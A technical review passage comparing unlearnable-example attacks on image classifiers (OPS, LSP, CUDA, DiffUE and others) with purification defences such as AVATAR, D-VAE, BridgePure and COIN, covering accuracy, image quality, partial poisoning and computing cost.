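JCDP clearly fails only against OPS. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang, Lu and colleagues, it restored accuracy to only 58.60%, about 29 points below AVATAR's result.

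Nobody has tested why, but JCDP differs from AVATAR in two ways that could matter. The first is that JCDP uses guidance, which pulls the output back towards the attacked image, most strongly at the pixel the denoiser has just repaired.

The second possible explanation is JCDP's smaller noising depth. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured an average length of 1.27 for the OPS change, or about 2.5 when colour values run from -1 to 1. At AVATAR's 100 steps, the change is seven or eight times the standard deviation of the added noise. At 50 steps it would be about 15 times, and the denoiser would be much less likely to correct the pixel's colour. Running JCDP on OPS without guidance would show which explanation is right, but Jiang and colleagues ran that test only on EM.

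Methods that don't use a generative model can remove the pixel. Orthogonal projection, another idea from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images, then removes the classifier's learned directions from every image. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' test on OPS, it reached 86.46% accuracy when combined with strong augmentation, against 71.62% for AVATAR. But it depends on a pattern that the whole class shares. In tests by Wang, Hu and colleagues, it reached 90.14% on LSP but 10.01% on SEP.

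### Smooth patterns

Diffusion purifiers have more trouble with smooth perturbations than with fine-grained ones, and the gap widens as the perturbations grow. In the clearest case, accuracy with AVATAR fell to 41.70% when Yu, Wang and colleagues enlarged LSP perturbations to an L2 norm of 4.0. Doubling the limit for TAP made no difference.

The simplified Gaussian case from the section on AVATAR predicts this, because the ideal denoiser keeps the same fraction of a pattern whatever the pattern's size. A larger TAP perturbation therefore leaves a larger but still negligible remnant, whereas LSP at four times the size leaves a remnant four times as large. This explanation for the measured drop in accuracy is an inference, but it is consistent with the results of ECLIPSE's diffusion stage, which did far worse on EM and LSP than on TAP.

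The size of the collapse may depend on the implementation, because this version of AVATAR did worse on ordinary LSP than either of the other published versions. The attack is also visible at this strength. A perturbation of length 4.0 typically changes each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 18 on the 0–255 scale, in coloured blocks eight pixels wide. It defeats only some defences, as adversarial training still reached 79.10% accuracy and D-VAE did even better.

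### Adversarial patterns

D-VAE's second decoder cannot isolate the perturbations of TAP and SEP, because it can reproduce only patterns that vary little within a class. For Gaussian features, the variation within a class has entropy

$$H=\frac{D}{2}\,(1+\ln 2\pi)+\sum_{d=1}^{D}\ln\sigma_d ,$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $\sigma_d$ is the spread of feature $d$. Small spreads give a low entropy, which is what the decoder needs. Yu, Wang and colleagues name adversarial perturbations as a likely exception. The attacker computes each one separately, to move a network's features a long way with a small change in the pixels. Two pictures of hens can therefore carry perturbations with the same effect on the network but no common pattern.

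D-VAE's success on both attacks therefore comes from its final reconstruction, which drops fine detail whether or not the second decoder has identified it. Losing this detail lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, where D-VAE reached 65.54% on TAP and 64.02% on SEP, compared with about 68% on EM, REM and LSP.

TAP is also the hardest attack for BridgePure, which still works against it but needs more pairs. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 pairs restored accuracy to only 88.60%, and 4,000 pairs raised it to 92.91%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with 4,000 pairs was still 3.3 points below the ceiling, the largest remaining gap among the nine attacks. A plausible reason is that the bridge must learn how the attacker's network would have responded to each picture, but no experiment has tested this.

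### Blurred images

The CUDA attack blurs each class of images with its own filter instead of adding a perturbation, and it doesn't limit how much any pixel can change.

*Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) models the attack as a matrix multiplication. If $x$ is the image as a column of numbers and $y$ is its class, the attacked image is $A_y x$. In the paper's simplified version of CUDA, $A_y$ has ones on its diagonal and a constant $a_y$ on either side, so every value gains $a_y$ times each of its two neighbours. The difference from the clean image, $(A_y-I)x$, depends on the image, so there is no fixed pattern that a defender could find by averaging and then subtract.

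The shortcut lies in the balance between coarse and fine detail. Away from the ends of the column, the matrix multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by

$$1+2a_y\cos\omega .$$

Uniform brightness has $\omega=0$, and a pattern that flips with every pixel has $\omega=\pi$. With $a_y=0.2$, the first is multiplied by 1.4 and the second by 0.6, so the finest detail keeps 43% of its strength relative to uniform brightness. With $a_y=0.3$, it keeps 25%. A network can tell these two classes apart by their sharpness, without recognizing the objects.

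Wang, Hu and colleagues say ECLIPSE is weak against such attacks because diffusion purification can remove only norm-constrained perturbations. That limit doesn't follow from their theorem about noise, which assumes no such constraint. A more likely explanation is that ordinary photographs are often slightly soft, so a denoiser leaves the softness in place.

### COIN, a defence against blur

Li, Wang and colleagues reasoned that a class filter stops being a shortcut if the filtering varies at random from pixel to pixel. Their defence, COIN, needs no training and no clean images. It processes each picture as follows:

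1. For every pixel, draw a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement, each between -2 and 2 pixels.
2. Go to the displaced point, wrapping around at the edge of the picture.
3. Replace the pixel with a weighted average of the four pixels around that point, with more weight on the closer ones.

The jitter gives every class a similar roughness, which probably masks the differences in sharpness. Li, Wang and colleagues built two more blurring attacks, VUDA and HUDA, which smear pictures vertically and horizontally. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

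| Defence | CUDA, CIFAR-10 | CUDA, CIFAR-100 | VUDA, CIFAR-10 | HUDA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.49 | 14.31 | 40.36 | 39.65 |
| AVATAR | 30.67 | 14.49 | 39.25 | 43.53 |
| ECLIPSE | 32.87 | 18.54 | 31.09 | 34.57 |
| JPEG compression | 45.10 | 33.62 | 51.49 | 49.89 |
| Adversarial training | 50.59 | 37.27 | 43.40 | 48.62 |
| COIN | 71.90 | 48.63 | 74.98 | 75.18 |

The two diffusion purifiers restore little accuracy, and ECLIPSE lowers it on VUDA and HUDA. The AVATAR row needs some caution because this paper shares several authors with the ECLIPSE paper, whose AVATAR figures apparently came from a model trained on only 2,000 images. If the same model was used here, nobody has yet measured how well a well-trained diffusion model works against CUDA. D-VAE and JCDP were not tested.

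COIN is clearly the best defence in this comparison, but it falls far short of restoring full accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 usually reaches about 94%, about 22 points higher than with COIN against CUDA. COIN also moves pixels by up to two positions, which does real damage to an image 32 pixels wide. On 100 classes of ImageNet, COIN reached 37.80%, about the same as adversarial training (37.82%). Li, Wang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points mean little.

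COIN also works on some additive attacks. It raised accuracy on OPS from 28.4% to 80.1%, presumably because the jitter moves the altered pixel and blends it with its neighbours. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work on all additive attacks, so they apply it only to pictures that a detector has flagged as blurred. The blurring filters darken the border of a picture, so the detector adds up the colour values along each of the picture's four edges, separately for red, green and blue, and passes the twelve sums to a linear classifier.

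On mixtures of three blurring attacks and three additive ones, the detector correctly classified 88% to 91% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.9% of images from 20 ImageNet classes. The mixtures contained no clean images. An attacker could probably evade the detector by cropping the dark border or using a filter that does not create one.

### Attacks built to resist purification

OPS, LSP and CUDA all predate the purifiers that are less effective against them. Some newer attacks are designed to survive purification or other countermeasures, and the evidence for each depends on which purifiers its developers tested.

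Wang, Hu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against their own purification method, ECLIPSE, and it faced the most complete set of defences. Under this attack, an undefended ResNet-18 reached 25.93% accuracy. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 80.98%, nearly as high as ECLIPSE did, and the diffusion stage alone raised it to 67.95%. The attack skips the noising and denoising, so these results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Such an attacker would have to backpropagate each adjustment through about 100 runs of the denoising network per image. Adjusting all of CIFAR-10 once would take five million runs and as many backward passes.

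DiffUE avoids this drawback by changing what a picture shows. Meerza and colleagues use a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into 512 numbers that describe its overall content and a noise map that holds the fine detail. The attack adjusts only the 512 numbers, and the decoder then draws a new picture from them and the original noise map. As in EM, the adjustments lower the loss of a network in training. DiffUE makes ten adjustments for each update of the network and stops when the network classifies more than 99% of the training images correctly.

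The adjustments are limited to 0.20 per number for CIFAR and 0.35 for ImageNet. Meerza and colleagues chose these limits by altering 50 of the 512 numbers in each of 2,000 images and looking for a largest pixel change of 4/255, half the limit they allowed the older attacks.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on DiffUE-poisoned data with no defense reached 10.79% accuracy. Adversarial augmentation raised this to 14.19%, adversarial training at 4/255 to 17.11% and JPEG compression to 17.22%. JCDP did best at 33.97%, but it reached 91.17% when applied to clean images. It is the only generative purifier that Meerza and colleagues tried, and they do not report its noising depth or how many clean images it used. AVATAR, D-VAE and BridgePure remain untested against DiffUE.

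JCDP may fail because the attacked picture comes out of a diffusion model, so it probably resembles the images another diffusion model would generate. JCDP's guidance then keeps the output close to the attacked picture. No experiment isolates this explanation.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, take a statistical approach. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution:

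$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

One method estimates the probability $p(c\mid x)$ of class $c$ from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to images that a ResNet-18 represents similarly. It then changes each image by up to 8/255 to raise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10 the estimated error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, and a classifier trained on the changed images reached 28.12%.

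Unlike EM, this attack still lowers accuracy when half the training images are clean. Training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the half altered by this attack lowered accuracy to 69.68%, while adding EM images instead raised it to 92.51%.

The theorem proves less than the word "provable" in the title suggests. It guarantees only that the optimisation does not lower its estimate of the Bayes error, which depends on the features of one network. People can still name the object in nearly every altered picture, so a classifier with a low error on them must exist, and the true Bayes error has hardly changed.

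Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested only one countermeasure, adversarial training, which brought accuracy back to 74.5%. They did not try any purifier. Their perturbations blur the boundaries between classes with small pixel changes, much as TAP does, and diffusion purifiers handle TAP well on CIFAR-10. Purification would therefore probably restore more accuracy than adversarial training did, but this is an untested guess.

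AntiPure and latent diffusion unlearning, two methods from 2025, aim to produce perturbations that survive purification and still prevent an image generator from learning a subject from a few pictures. This is a different task because success depends on the images the generator produces rather than a classifier's accuracy.

### Is invisible protection impossible?

AVATAR's theorem doesn't show that invisible protection is impossible, because its guarantee is vacuous. Wang, Lu and colleagues make the more modest claim that they know of no protection that resists diffusion purification. BridgePure's near-complete recovery of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is strong evidence for this when the changes are small and additive and the scraper has pairs of protected and unprotected images. The claim is too broad if it covers every attack, since Li, Wang and colleagues found two diffusion purifiers ineffective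 against CUDA.

The claim is weaker for purifiers that have no pairs, since REM largely survived AVATAR on ImageNet and FUSE may have survived D-VAE.

The Gaussian case also gives no support for impossibility. Suppose the attacker moves a class by a distance $d$ along one direction, and real images vary along that direction with variance $v$. Before purification, the class has moved by $d/\sqrt{v}$ standard deviations. Write $r=(1-\alpha_{t^*})/\alpha_{t^*}$ for the ratio of noise to image at the chosen depth. After noising and ideal denoising, the shift is

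$$\frac{d\sqrt{v}}{v+r}$$

standard deviations. Very fine patterns have a tiny $v$, and the denoiser removes them. Very smooth ones have a large $v$, and natural variation hides them. The shift is largest in between, at $v=r$, where the denoiser keeps exactly half of it.

At AVATAR's 100 steps, the attacker's best direction is one along which real images have a standard deviation of about 0.34. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 at every value of a CIFAR-10 image has $d\approx3.5$, which leaves a shift of about five standard deviations, and a classifier could easily learn that. At 500 steps the shift would be at most half a standard deviation, but little of the picture would remain. Real photographs are not Gaussian, and an attacker would need a suitable direction for each of ten classes. Even so, invisible protection that survives moderate noise is possible in principle, at least against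 a purifier that does not know the pattern.

The claim that changes to a picture's content survive purification rests on DiffUE and a single purifier. Unlike pixel noise, such changes also have the drawback of altering the content of the image the owner publishes. Meerza and colleagues describe typical results as gentle shifts in lighting and subtle changes of tone. An optional version of the attack steers the change towards a chosen attribute, such as curly or black hair, and the portrait then shows a visibly different person.

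How much this matters depends on the owner. Meerza and colleagues asked 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators to rate altered pictures, including some of their own portraits. The participants found 98.5% of the DiffUE images usable, the same share as for unaltered images, and rated their naturalness 4.65 out of 5, compared with 4.90 for the unaltered ones. They accepted only 56.5% of the EM images, even with the perturbation limited to 4/255. But a picture can look natural and still differ from the original. Someone sharing holiday photographs may not mind warmer light, whereas a photographer who chose the light, or a museum that documents paintings, probably would.

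The claim that DiffUE changes pixels half as much as its rivals is doubtful. On ImageNet, its peak signal-to-noise ratio is 32.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5.8 on the 0–255 scale. That is more than the maximum change of 4 that Meerza and colleagues aimed for. They report 29.1 decibels for EM, which implies a typical error of about 9, although its limit was 8. Some other step, perhaps resizing, must have contributed to both errors. The comparison still favours DiffUE, but the measurements don't settle how large the changes are.

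BridgePure would be the hardest test for both CUDA and DiffUE, because it learns the change from examples and does not need the change to look unnatural. Against CUDA it would have to learn one filter per class, and Kim and Sandoval-Segura have already recovered much of the lost accuracy with plain sharpening. Like REM, DiffUE computes a separate adjustment for each picture, and BridgePure needed about 1,000 pairs to bring accuracy on REM-poisoned CIFAR-10 close to the ceiling. Nobody has yet published either test.

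## What purification costs: clean-data accuracy, image detail and computing time

Purifying images that were never poisoned lowers accuracy, and people will often do this without knowing the images are clean. Purification also takes computing time, and some methods need clean images that people could have used to train a classifier directly.

### Accuracy lost on unpoisoned images

Yu, Wang and colleagues applied several defences to clean data to measure the loss in accuracy, and the table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy after each one. They did not run AVATAR on ImageNet.

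| Treatment of the unpoisoned images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57 | 77.61 | 80.52 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 70.72 | 76.78 |
| Greyscale | 92.74 | 71.59 | 76.92 |
| AVATAR | 89.61 | 61.09 | – |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 85.47 | 57.85 | 72.90 |

D-VAE lowers clean-data accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.7 on ImageNet and 6.9 on CIFAR-100. AVATAR lowers it by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.5 on CIFAR-100. Greyscale does about as little harm as D-VAE, but it fails against most attacks.

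The 16.5-point figure for AVATAR is probably too high. Dolatabadi and colleagues restored accuracy on EM to within about 9 points of the ceiling in their own CIFAR-100 test. A purifier should do at least as well on clean images as on poisoned ones, so the accuracy loss on clean images in that test is unlikely to have been more than about 9 points. The two papers agree closely on CIFAR-10.

The accuracy D-VAE loses by purifying clean images accounts for nearly all of its shortfall on some attacks but not on others. On the ImageNet subset, D-VAE restored accuracy to 76.56% on TAP and 76.06% on LSP, less than a point below the 76.78% it reached on clean images. Removing the poison more thoroughly would therefore barely raise accuracy there. On CIFAR-10 poisoned with REM, it reached 86.38%, seven points below its result on clean images, so some of the poison probably survived.

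The penalty may be larger for small classifiers. MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones, reached 83.61% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after D-VAE purification. Yu, Wang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on unprotected images without purification, but it reached 90.60% in tests by Wang, Lu and colleagues, who used fewer images and trained for longer.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ECLIPSE lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 90.43%, and the average loss over five networks was 4.6 points. The 4.41-point lead they report over earlier defences is the gap between ECLIPSE and JPEG compression. Adversarial training was only 0.7 points behind ECLIPSE on average.

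On ImageNet, ECLIPSE lowered a DenseNet-121's clean-data accuracy by 5.1 points, the same drop as for the ResNet-18. Its diffusion stage alone lowered the DenseNet-121's accuracy by 4.7 points but didn't harm the ResNet-18's, so denoising large images can lower accuracy. Losses also vary between laboratories. Greyscale lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.6 points on the ImageNet images of Yu, Wang and colleagues, and by 15.2 on those of Wang, Hu and colleagues.

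Jiang and colleagues don't report clean-data accuracy for JCDP, but Meerza and colleagues later measured it at 91.17% on CIFAR-10. Wang, Lu and colleagues don't report it for BridgePure. Scrapers need this figure if their collection mixes protected and unprotected pictures, but not if they know that every picture is protected.

### When the penalty is worth paying

Suppose that a dataset is either clean or fully poisoned, and that the probability of poisoning is $q$. Purification gains $g$ points of accuracy if the set is poisoned and costs $c$ points if it is clean. It raises expected accuracy when

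$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Based on Yu, Wang and colleagues' averages over all attacks, purifying with D-VAE is worthwhile only if the chance of poisoning is above about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100. For AVATAR, the thresholds are about 7% and 26%. A firm that puts the risk of sabotage at 1% should therefore not purify routinely, even with D-VAE.

Training a model on the untreated data first can avoid unnecessary purification. If an availability attack covers the whole dataset, the images look normal, but the model scores perhaps 15% on clean test images instead of 94%. A hundred labelled clean images are enough to detect a drop that large, so someone who has them can purify the data only if the model fails. This test would miss an attack that covers only part of the data, since the model could still score well.

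### What happens to the pictures

Two measures compare a processed image with its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) over all colour values:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

Doubling the error lowers the ratio by 6 decibels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images, $a$ and $b$, in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+k_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+k_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+k_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+k_2)}.$$

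Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two images, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Blur lowers the score because it removes variation.

On CIFAR-10, Wang, Lu and colleagues found that BridgePure's output was closer to the originals than the protected images were, by both measures. The other purifiers they tested, which have to rebuild each picture from a noisy or compressed version, left the images further from the originals than the attack had.

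Yu, Wang and colleagues report 28 to 30 decibels for D-VAE, but they compare the purified image with the attacked one, so these figures don't show how close the purified image is to the original. At 28 decibels, the two images typically differ by about 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. If D-VAE had completely removed a perturbation of 8, the purified image would differ from the original by about 6, less than the attacked image did. If it had kept the perturbation and added unrelated errors, the difference would be about 13. The comparison by Wang, Lu and colleagues suggests that the difference is more than 8, meaning that the purified image is further from the original than the attacked one was.

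Pixel error alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy purification loses on clean data. JPEG at quality 10 and AVATAR both leave images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 decibels, but in Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests on clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.99% with JPEG and 90.16% with AVATAR. A likely reason is that a diffusion model replaces lost detail with plausible new detail, so its output still resembles the photographs used to test the classifier, while JPEG at this quality leaves flat blocks.

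Lost detail matters more to someone who wants the pictures themselves. On protected photographs of cars, Wang, Lu and colleagues found that DiffPure blurred the headlights, tyres and wheel hubs, while BridgePure with 500 pairs kept their texture. On paintings protected with Glaze and Mist, they compared BridgePure with three other methods by eye. GrIDPure and NoisyUpscaling left visible patterns. PDM removed the patterns about as well as BridgePure but smoothed the sharp brushstrokes, which someone imitating the artist's style would want to keep.

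### Sets that are only partly poisoned

A saboteur often controls only some of the images in a dataset, and purifying all of them damages the clean ones needlessly. Yu, Wang and colleagues train a classifier on the patterns that D-VAE estimates, flag the images it labels correctly, and purify only those. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 80% of the images poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned. The share of clean images wrongly flagged can be calculated from the precision and the share of poisoned images caught, which was at least 99% in every case.

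| Attack | Precision, 20% poisoned | Clean images wrongly flagged | Precision, 80% poisoned | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 70.9% | 10% | 97.8% | 9% |
| LSP | 47.2% | 28% | 96.8% | 13% |
| OPS | 42.0% | 34% | 92.4% | 33% |
| REM | 31.2% | 55% | 95.1% | 21% |

The 10% for EM is what guessing among ten classes would give, so the classifier has learned almost nothing about the real objects. The higher rates for LSP, OPS and REM suggest that the classifier also learned some real features and used them to label clean images correctly. Guessing limits precision when poison is rare. If 1% of a ten-class dataset is poisoned and the method wrongly flags a tenth of the clean images, only about 9% of the flagged images are poisoned. Lucky guesses would be less common in a dataset with more classes.

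After D-VAE treatment, accuracy was 93.50% with 20% of the images carrying EM noise and 92.26% with 80%. Comparing results from different papers gives an idea of how much the treatment adds. With half of the images carrying EM noise and no treatment, Zhang, Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 92.51%, half a point less than the 93.0% D-VAE gave with either 40% or 60% of the images poisoned. With 20% poisoned, it may be better to discard the flagged images. Wang, Lu and colleagues' classifier reached 94.01% when trained on 40,000 clean images, 80% of the training set, which is more than D-VAE achieved on any attack at this level. But discarding everything flagged would also remove clean images flagged by mistake, leaving about 36,000 clean images for EM and only about 18,000 for REM, which reduces that advantage.

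Purification should help more when most of the training set is poisoned. When 80% is poisoned, only 10,000 clean images remain, and D-VAE reached between 90.9% and 92.3% accuracy across seven attacks. In earlier tests, training on clean images alone gave 82.6% with 5,000 images and 91.16% with 25,000.

For TAP and SEP, the detection step may not improve accuracy. With only 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 90.55% for TAP and 90.86% for SEP, about the same as when all of them were poisoned. Purifying an entirely clean set gives 93.29%. D-VAE can't isolate these attacks' patterns, so the detecting classifier probably has no useful shortcut to learn, but Yu, Wang and colleagues report no detection rates for either attack.

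### Computing time

The table combines single-GPU computing times from Yu, Wang and colleagues and from Wang, Lu and colleagues. The times for 25,000 images are calculated from the reported time for a batch of 64, which was 138 seconds for BridgePure and 165 seconds for DiffPure at its smallest noising depth.

| Step | Time | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Training one ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | 16 minutes | RTX 3090 |
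| Adversarial training of one classifier, CIFAR-10 | 229 minutes | RTX 3090 |
| Training D-VAE twice, CIFAR-10 | 23 minutes | RTX 3090 |
| Running D-VAE three times over CIFAR-10 | under 2 minutes | RTX 3090 |
| Training BridgePure, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 22.5 hours | A100 |
| Training BridgePure, ImageNet subset | 24 hours | A100 |
| Purifying 25,000 ImageNet images with BridgePure | about 15 hours | A100 |
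| Purifying 25,000 ImageNet images with DiffPure | about 18 hours | A100 |

D-VAE is by far the fastest purifier with published times. It adds about 25 minutes in total, no matter how many classifiers the user then trains. Training ten classifiers takes about three hours with D-VAE, including purification, and 38 hours with adversarial training. Yu, Wang and colleagues give no times for ImageNet, where they cut D-VAE's training from 60 passes through the data to 20 to save computation.

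People would choose BridgePure for its accuracy, since it saves time over adversarial training only if it purifies several sets or serves several classifiers. Ordinary training saves about 213 minutes per classifier, so it takes between six and seven classifiers to make up for BridgePure's 22.5 hours of training. The real number is higher, because the A100 is a faster GPU and the estimate leaves out the time to purify the images.

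Shorter training may be enough. On WebFace, Wang, Lu and colleagues stopped after 40,000 of the usual 100,000 steps, which took 7.5 hours. Classifiers trained on the purified faces reached 87.6% to 87.9% accuracy, compared with 87.5% to 87.6% after the full training. The researchers used 4,000 pairs in this test and report no similar check on CIFAR or ImageNet.

Once trained, a bridge can clean any number of pictures of the same kind that carry the same protection. Running it over all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 770 GPU-hours, or a day on 32 GPUs. DiffPure would need about 920 GPU-hours at its smallest depth and several times as many at greater depths, because each extra step runs the network again. That much computing is trivial for a company but substantial for a hobbyist, who might also lack the hardware. Wang, Lu and colleagues used GPUs with 40 gigabytes of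 memory for CIFAR and 80 gigabytes for ImageNet.

No comparable times are available for the other diffusion purifiers. Jiang and colleagues say that JCDP takes about 70% less time than methods based on adversarial training. Unlike AVATAR, JCDP has to compute a gradient through a second network at every denoising step. ECLIPSE needs very few images, but it is unlikely to be quick because it trains its diffusion model for 250,000 steps.

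### Using the clean images directly

Adding labelled clean images to the training set takes no more computing than ordinary training, but it restores less accuracy than BridgePure. On CIFAR-10, BridgePure reached 91.9% with 500 clean images, while adding 4,000 clean images gave 80.3%. The gap was smallest on TAP, where adding 4,000 images gave 84.9% and BridgePure reached 86.8% with 500. Going by the result of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, reaching about 91% with clean images alone would take roughly 25,000.

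A similar test of the other purifiers would use the same number of clean images both ways. Neither the ECLIPSE paper nor Jiang and colleagues' main experiments on JCDP include such a test, but the published results allow a rough estimate. Training on 5,000 clean images gives an error of 17.4%, and training on 25,000 gives 8.8%. If the error follows a power law in the number of images $n$, it is proportional to $n^{-0.42}$. This predicts 81% accuracy for 4,000 clean images, close to the 80.3% measured with the protected images included, so the protected images evidently contributed little.

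The same curve predicts about 87% accuracy for the 10,000 images that JCDP uses. Excluding OPS, JCDP averaged 91.2% in the 2025 test, so it would probably beat 87% by about four points on most attacks but fall far below it on OPS. JCDP also doesn't need those images to be labelled.

With 2,000 images, ECLIPSE averages 83.8%, about ten points above the 74% or so that the curve predicts. The lead shrinks to about two points with 4,000 images. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave ECLIPSE 4,000 clean images, its mean accuracy was 82.4% on the five attacks that both papers tested (EM, REM, LSP, TAP and AR). Adding 4,000 labelled images to the training set gave 80.3% on the same five. So small a gain hardly justifies training a diffusion model, unless the images would be expensive to label.

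D-VAE needs no clean images, so users can add any they have to the purified set. Yu, Wang and colleagues did not test this. The gain would probably be small on CIFAR-10, where D-VAE already restores accuracy to about 90%. It could be larger on CIFAR-100, where D-VAE ended 14 points below the ceiling in the 2025 test.
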